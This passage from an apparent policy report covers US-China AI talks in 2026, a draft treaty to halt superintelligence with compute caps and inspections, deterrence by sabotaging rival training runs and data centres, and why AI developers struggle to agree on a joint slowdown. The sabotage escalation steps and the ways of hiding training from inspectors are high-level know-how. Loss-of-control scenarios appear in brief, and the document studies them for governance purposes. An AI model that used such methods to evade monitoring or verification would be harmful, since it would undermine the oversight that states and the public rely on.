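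Xinhua's account mentions none of this. This omission isn't a denial, since official summaries are short and China accepted a narrower promise about nuclear weapons in 2024. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or be monitored. Until China confirms the understanding, the 2024 statement is the only commitment on military AI that both governments have made publicly.

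| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Both leaders affirmed it | Official summary agrees |
| Government dialogue, 2026 | Agreed in May, with a first round in September | Agrees |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed | Agrees, without published details |
| Exchange of testing methods, November 2026 | Bessent expected it | Not in the official report from Shenzhen |
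| Guardrails, November 2026 | Both leaders think them good | General aim of safety and human control |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Both leaders agreed | Not in the official report from Shenzhen |

Even the confirmed items need officials to carry them out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to test models, define thresholds and follow up.

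### The three-power declaration and the chip dispute

Later on 19 November, Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints the full text, whose four points cover reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear risks. None of them mentions AI. On nuclear risks, the leaders promised only a dialogue, with no date. They did not repeat the Biden-Xi statement on human control and extend it to Russia, though this point would have been a natural place to do so. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

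The declaration also left out the nuclear arms treaty that Trump has wanted since his first term. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* attributes China's reluctance to the size of its arsenal, which has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. A country that is far behind has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it there. China has the same reason to be wary of limits on AI chips, since it has far less compute than the United States.

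The same day, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). A day later he said that the United States and China could work together on safeguards, but added that "whoever wins SI wins", as quoted in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

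Those positions can be compatible. Trump seems willing to deal directly with China but not to accept an international regulator or a limit on the most advanced models. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted by Global Times, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent said something similar when he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

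China is unlikely to be content with that division of labour. Washington issued its November chip rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Beijing could reimpose its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, as the ban's suspension was due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The wider trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The incident channel can survive such a quarrel because it requires so little of either government. An agreement that required inspections of data centres would be much easier for either side to use as leverage.

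### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed plan for a US-China agreement to restrain AI development comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which might take decades. Existing AI would stay in use.

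Scher and colleagues propose an agreement governed by an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. The council could admit other states with great power or particular leverage over AI. It would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly, but the agreement would be open to as many countries as possible. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections.

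The main limit would bar developers from using more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations to train a model. Training runs that use between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The maximum is severe, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations, and California's threshold for frontier models is 100 times higher.

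Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The table gives rough training times, assuming each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second and no efficiency is lost when the chips work together. The last column is for a training run 1,000 times the limit.

| H100-equivalents | 10<sup>22</sup> operations | 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 10<sup>27</sup> operations |
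|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000,000 | 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 12 days |

So a small unmonitored cluster could not do much with current methods, but those methods are improving. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, the 16 chips could match a model at today's upper limit in nine days instead of two years. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable, because inspectors would otherwise eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers.

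To verify compliance, members would first have to find existing chips, using sales records, intelligence, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They would track new chips from the factory, which is easier because few factories make them. Inspectors would then need regular physical access to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones, at least until someone developed tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips. The ban on research would be harder to verify, but Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to break it. Governments could interview them.

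Countries that stayed out of the coalition would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. If any country, member or not, still worked towards superintelligence, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt the project. The plan has to cover outsiders because, by the paper's estimate, a pact between only the United States and China would gain just a couple of years before the next country caught up. An American pause without China would gain about six months.

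The proposal assumes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and on that assumption a loose agreement that lets one project through is worth little. A government that rates the danger lower will see the terms as a very large sacrifice, because it would have to restrict research, open its data centres to a rival and give up better AI for decades. The paper accepts that the political will does not exist and suggests starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The two governments have so far got about as far as the incident channel on such measures.

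### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang offers a way to restrain rivals without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's project before it produced superintelligence, because the state would lose whether the rival controlled the system or lost control of it. Since each power expects this, neither should try to race ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

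The sabotage could escalate in steps. A state might begin by spying on the project, then have hackers or insiders quietly spoil its training runs. It could then openly attack the data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the building. To reduce the risk of a wider war, the paper recommends making these steps clear in advance, building large data centres away from cities, and allowing inspections that could reassure rivals.

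The nuclear comparison is weak partly because a nuclear power retaliates after an attack, which is hard to miss. A state trying to prevent AI dominance must attack first, based on its own judgement that a rival's training run is a bid for dominance. Commercial developers run large training jobs all the time, so the state may start a war over an ordinary product if it acts on suspicion, but may act too late if it waits to be certain.

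Sabotage may also fail to stop a determined state. If a project needs two years of undisturbed work and a rival's attacks destroy three months of progress every six months, the project would still finish in just under four years. Meanwhile, the target would improve its security, keep copies of its models elsewhere and perhaps spread training over many sites. Bombing would do more damage, but Rendall and colleagues doubted that such attacks would happen, partly because both countries have nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage is the most believable threat, but it is also the least likely to work for long.

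Even an imperfect threat could help a pact. In the trust dilemma from *The Manhattan Trap*, a state that would get 9 by racing alone had to be at least 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back. If the rival could disable half of all attempts to race alone, leaving both states with 1, as if both had raced, then racing alone would be worth 5 on average and holding back alone would be worth 0.5 instead of 0. The confidence needed would fall to about 9 per cent. The example leaves out the harm a war would do, which could easily outweigh everything else in it.

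In practice, sabotage and inspection interfere with each other. An inspector needs to know where the chips are, how they are connected and where their power comes from, and a saboteur needs the same information. A government that fears attack will want to hide its data centres or put them underground, which will make them harder for its rival to inspect. Secret attacks on permitted facilities would also give a member a good reason to leave the pact. Deterrence could therefore support a pact if the parties reserve sabotage for proven violations, as the draft treaty does with its last-resort measures, but the pact will probably collapse if each side keeps sabotaging the other while claiming to cooperate.

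### What would let a pact last

A pact between rivals needs a danger that both would rather avoid than exploit. The United States and China come closest to sharing such a danger with nuclear weapons, out-of-control AI agents and terrorists' access to dangerous tools. Cooperation against these threats has little effect on the race between the two countries, so neither gains much by cheating. Xiao similarly argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Loss of control over superintelligence would be a greater shared danger, but Trump does not talk as if he believes in it, and Xi's calls for human control are too general to show what he would give up to prevent it.

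The other two conditions are that each side can see whether its rival complies, and that a side that cheated would need a long time to gain a decisive advantage. The less time cheating would take, the sooner the other side must detect it. An inspection every few months would be enough if gaining a decisive advantage took five years, but if it took two weeks, even continuous inspection might leave no time to respond.

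The draft treaty is weakest on hidden chips and on open withdrawal. Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by the equivalent of more than a million H100s, so outsiders are unlikely to be able to account for every group of 16. With 10,000 hidden H100s, a small fraction of even the lowest estimate, China could exceed the upper training limit in little more than a day, but a run 1,000 times larger would take three years. Hidden chips are therefore a serious problem, though others may have time to notice before a much larger run finishes.

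Open withdrawal would be faster. A state that expelled the inspectors and used a million monitored chips could finish the larger run in 12 days. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, so China could reasonably fear its far greater capacity to break out. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips makes breakout quick, and they estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if members dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. Dismantling them would make the pact far more stable, but it would end most uses of AI that the treaty is meant to preserve. A middle course would be to cap each side's chips at a similar number, which would require the United States to give up much more than China.

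### Allies outside the room

American allies disliked the Shenzhen summit even though it decided little. European leaders met in Berlin the same day to support Ukraine, and German chancellor Friedrich Merz said "a Yalta format will not bring peace". He was referring to the 1945 conference at which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union shaped post-war Europe. Smaller Asia-Pacific countries worried that the great powers would overlook their interests, according to Financial Express' *Nuclear risks, supply of petroleum*. These reactions were about Ukraine and regional security more than AI, but allies would probably react the same way if they learned of an AI deal after it was made.

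US allies and partners would judge a deal by what Washington gave up. Few would object to an incident channel or a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, since both make them safer too. They would be much more worried if Washington relaxed its chip controls in return for Chinese promises, after asking the Dutch and Japanese to give up sales for years. Taiwan has the most to fear. Xi raised its status at the same meeting as AI safety, and according to Xinhua, Trump answered that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence.

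A treaty like the draft would also bind allies directly. France would have no seat on the original council, yet the upper limit would probably stop Mistral AI from training new models as large as those it already sells. West Germany faced a similar situation when the superpowers negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it eventually joined. Unlike that treaty, which did not depend on West German factories, an AI treaty would need Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean cooperation to track new chips and to keep chip-making machines away from outsiders. The Netherlands and South Korea could reasonably ask for seats on the council in return. Taiwan would have as strong a claim as either, but China would almost certainly refuse to share the council with it.

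## Alliances among AI developers, and between developers and states

Any agreement between the United States and China on frontier AI would have to bind companies, because companies own the models. These companies already have alliances. Most are contracts that exchange money for compute, often between a developer and a firm that sells a competing model. Agreements to develop AI more carefully are newer and much weaker.

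### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2019 and became its only cloud provider. By October 2025 it owned about 27 per cent of the company. Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) published that month, it had exclusive rights to OpenAI's models and a share of OpenAI's revenue until a panel of independent experts confirmed that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence.

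Microsoft would therefore have lost its exclusive rights just as they became most valuable. This resembles Fearon's commitment problem, and Microsoft gave up a lot to escape it. In April 2026 the companies dropped the AGI condition. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud, though they normally appear first on Microsoft's Azure. Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to the models through 2032. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap, however far its technology advances.

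OpenAI will also gradually stop sharing its frontier research with Microsoft, except where Microsoft needs it to sell the products. Microsoft will have the finished models but less of the knowledge needed to build the next ones. It is now training its own frontier models, which makes it a direct competitor of OpenAI, as Sweezy (2026) points out in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*.

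Microsoft and OpenAI still need each other. Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, almost 11 per cent of its sales, and still held a 24 per cent stake in the company, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

The new terms also helped Amazon, whose $50 billion arrangement with OpenAI had reportedly led Microsoft to consider legal action. Two months after that investment, Amazon made a similar deal with Anthropic, according to GeekWire's *Amazon doubles down on Anthropic with $25B investment*. Amazon now funds and supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic, which are each other's main rivals. States in opposing alliances seldom share a patron like this, so "blocs" is a misleading description of the companies' ties.

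### Anthropic's investors and suppliers

Anthropic published many of its contracts when it applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Amazon had invested about $18 billion and committed up to $15 billion more, and Google had invested about $23 billion and committed another $20 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Much of the money goes back to the investors. In its April deal with Amazon, for example, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion over ten years, largely on chips that Amazon designs, in return for up to five gigawatts of capacity.

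| Company | Stake after the November listing | Anthropic's spending commitment | Sells Anthropic's models | Makes competing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% | At least $110 billion to 2036 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 13.7% | At least $114.5 billion to 2033 | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Bought shares alongside the listing | $44.9 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Broadcom | Bought shares alongside the listing | $161.2 billion in equipment leases | No | No |
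| SpaceXAI | None reported | Up to $120.5 billion | No | Yes |

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* reports the stakes in Anthropic. Anthropic also rents computing power from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes the rival Grok models and has no reported stake in Anthropic.

Anthropic also depends on the cloud companies for customers. In the first half of 2026, 48 per cent of its revenue came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Anthropic warns investors that these companies can see its prices and could favour their own models. Leaving Amazon would be difficult because, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic must pay the full minimum whether or not it uses the capacity, and can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach.

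Broadcom, a chip company, leases chips to Anthropic and will lend it the rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in promissory notes instead of cash. Broadcom normally charges 9 per cent interest a year, which it adds to the debt every quarter. At that rate, a billion dollars of rent deferred for four years would become a debt of about $1.43 billion.

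These ties give the investors little formal control over Anthropic. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes, and Amazon has no seat on the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, generally chooses a majority of the board.

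The investors' main leverage is the compute they supply, but withholding it would hurt them too. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $214 billion on the first day of trading. If Amazon held back compute to help its own models, it would damage that stake and lose a very large customer. Competitors can stay in such an arrangement for years because each would lose heavily by ending it.

### Cooperation on safety

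Developers give up much less when they share safety information. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for research on the safety of the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, outside threats and worrying new capabilities. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models through distillation.

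Like the Five Eyes' intercepts, these warnings go out of date, which should help the forum last. But the forum doesn't limit what any member can build. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone a little further by testing each other's models. In 2025 each relaxed some safeguards so that the other could look for dangerous behaviour, and both published the results.

Developers would give up far more by slowing down, and support for doing so has far exceeded commitments to it. Signing the open letter "Pacing the Frontier," published in July 2026, does not oblige a company to do anything. Amodei's September essay proposed that developers admit outside evaluators to work inside their companies, coordinate with one another on the pace of progress, and support cooperation between countries, but he committed Anthropic only to admitting evaluators.

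OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", but he too promised only to admit evaluators, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Musk replied "Dario is right" but made no commitment for his company. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said at Davos in January that a somewhat slower pace would be better for society but would require coordination.

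Anthropic has begun the first step by giving staff from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, access similar to an employee's. On the second, the blogger thezvi concludes from Anthropic's share filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the company will not pace the frontier alone. In his reading, Anthropic is also telling investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve AI.

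When the shares began trading on 19 November, Amodei made what sounds like a stronger promise. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe. The promise covers only Anthropic, which decides for itself when it is confident, so an outsider would find it hard to show that the company had broken it.

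### Why a joint slowdown would be hard to keep

In the economics of cartels, an agreement is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving it, and AI developers would find it hard to meet that test. Suppose four developers each take in $17 billion a quarter, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, and agree to delay their next models by six months. If one releases its model early and captures a tenth of the other three companies' revenue during that time, it gains about $10 billion. To prevent this, the other three would have to threaten a penalty at least that large, or all four would have to fear the next models enough to forgo the money.

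The agreement could not last long if close competitors stayed outside it. American developers are often only weeks apart, so the group would have to include nearly all of them. Zuckerberg's answer suggests that Meta would be hard to recruit. A year-long pause would probably need the Chinese developers too.

An agreement to slow down would need a way to detect cheating even if every company joined. Competitors can see a new product, but not a training run or a model that a company uses only to speed up its own research, so a company could keep its promise to delay a release while moving ahead in private. The best answer so far is embedded evaluators. If one organisation had staff inside every member company, it could confirm that all of them were observing a limit without revealing how any company's models worked to the others. The members would still have to agree on what counted as slowing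 down, because better training methods can make a model more capable without more compute.

Investors are a smaller obstacle to a short pause than they may seem. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, and it raised roughly $105 billion in November. About $71 billion of its purchase commitments and leases fall due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Its existing models would also keep bringing in money during a pause in training. The founders' votes protect them from shareholders who object. According to a Hindustan Times headline, the filing revealed that Anthropic had already paused training for about a month.

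A long pause would be much harder to afford. Anthropic has another $830 billion of commitments after that first year, and it can meet them only by growing. The remaining funding from Amazon and Google also depends on growth. Amazon pays in $5 billion instalments as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones, and Google can tie its funding to revenue targets. Anthropic redacted the targets, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a pause would have to last before Anthropic missed them.

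### What competition law allows

A joint slowdown might also be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually find agreements between rivals to restrict output illegal without weighing their benefits. For most other kinds of cooperation, they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition.

Safety is a weak defence under US antitrust law when competitors agree not to compete. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that competitors could not justify such a ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models, they would face much the same objection, and customers who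 proved that the agreement had harmed them could claim three times their losses.

Under American law, AI companies can usually do safety research together, exchange warnings about attacks and write technical standards through an open process. They can also lobby together for a law that would slow them all, and any of them can pause on its own. The legal risk arises when one company pauses in return for a competitor's promise to do the same.

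European Union law is slightly more accommodating. It also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that meet four conditions. An exempt agreement must improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. In 1999 the European Commission used this exemption to let washing-machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models. It accepted that the reductions in energy use and pollution outweighed the loss of choice.

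In a less encouraging case in 2021, the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. AI developers would argue that, unlike the carmakers, they were withholding something dangerous rather than an improvement, but they would have to prove the danger of models that did not yet exist. An agreement to withhold models that failed a published safety test would be closer to the washing-machine case than a general promise to slow down would be.

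Governments can remove much of this legal risk. The US Defense Production Act allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a legal defence against competition claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the act in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. A law that set the same limit for every developer would be simpler, because companies that obey a law are not making an agreement with one another.

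Competition authorities have been easier on the investment ties. In 2024 the British authority decided that Amazon's and Google's early partnerships with Anthropic did not qualify for investigation under its merger rules. But Anthropic tells investors that its links with the cloud companies have attracted antitrust scrutiny and may attract more. For now, a developer runs less legal risk by taking billions of dollars from a competitor to speed up its growth than by agreeing with that competitor to limit it.

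### Developers and Washington

The US government is now trying to coordinate the developers itself. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". Meta, which did not want a general slowdown, probably joined because the accord does not call for one.

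Defence contracts create firmer ties between developers and states. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft let OpenAI serve American national-security customers on any cloud, even while Microsoft still had exclusive rights.

These contracts led to the most serious dispute so far between a developer and its own government. Anthropic did not allow the military to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused to lift these restrictions in February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with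 the Pentagon.

Losing the $200 million contract mattered little by itself, since it was worth about 1 per cent of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter. The supply-chain label was a greater threat because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth claimed that it barred anyone who did business with the military from doing business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the Pentagon, and they also supply Anthropic's computing power and bring in almost half its revenue. If they had followed Hegseth's broad reading, Anthropic could hardly have continued. They kept selling its models to customers outside defence. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

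Each side still needed the other. Amodei later visited the White House to discuss Mythos, a model with unusual cyber abilities. In the June export-control shutdown, the government showed that it could also stop Anthropic from serving foreigners. Anthropic then signed the September accord. The dispute suggests that an American developer can refuse its government a particular use of its models and survive, as long as its commercial partners and the courts don't abandon it.

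### Developers and Beijing

Chinese developers have much less protection. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass security assessments and register with the internet regulator. State funds also hold small "golden shares" that carry special rights. One fund owns 1 per cent of an important ByteDance subsidiary and appoints one of its directors. In November 2020, regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a finance company, two days before trading was due to begin, after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in public.

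The Chinese government also influences which chips developers use. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei's processors, but that technical problems had forced the company to use Nvidia's instead. The newspaper also reported that the internet regulator told large companies that year to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Chinese companies do not always follow Beijing's preferences, but none could expect a court to overturn a direct order from the leadership.

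Under a pact to restrain AI development, Beijing could probably make its developers slow down sooner than Washington could, because it would not need new legislation or a long court case. Outsiders would find it harder to check whether Beijing had done so. American developers publish share filings, have employees who speak to the press and have begun to admit independent evaluators. Their compliance may therefore be easier to verify, although they may be less obedient.

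### Whether a developer could side with another state

Developers already make agreements with foreign governments. Anthropic has opened an office in Singapore and signed a memorandum with its government on adopting AI responsibly. After the Pentagon dispute, the Financial Times reported that British officials hoped to persuade Anthropic to expand in London and list its shares there as well. Foreign states also own small stakes in the leading American developers. MGX, an Emirati state-backed fund, has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The US government has tolerated or encouraged most of these ties.

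Acting against Washington's wishes would be far harder. American export law applies to the technology wherever it is, so a developer would not escape it by moving its headquarters abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as an export, even in California. A foreign government also could not simply buy the company. A US committee reviews foreign investments for security risks, and at Anthropic the founders' special share would outvote every other shareholder on most matters.

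The developer would also leave most of its compute behind. Anthropic's main suppliers are American companies subject to the same export rules, and Anthropic would still owe them hundreds of billions of dollars. Researchers could resign and start again elsewhere, since American law doesn't generally stop them from working for a company in an allied country. They would take valuable knowledge but need chips that Washington could refuse to license.

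Chinese developers face similar limits. Manus, which makes AI agents, was founded in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese regulators prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Beijing could still intervene after the move to Singapore, partly because founders and staff still had ties to China.

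A developer's one way to defy its government is to publish its model. American export rules generally do not cover software that anyone can freely obtain, although the government might change the rules or intervene if it learned of the plan in time. Publishing the model would also help every rival state, not only the intended partner, and would give away much of what the company had to sell.

A foreign government gains more by making arrangements, such as getting a working copy of a model on its own soil, while the developer's home government still approves. If Washington later ordered the developer to end the service, the host government could keep the machines running. That would be a breach with both the United States and the company, so an ally would probably risk it only in an emergency.
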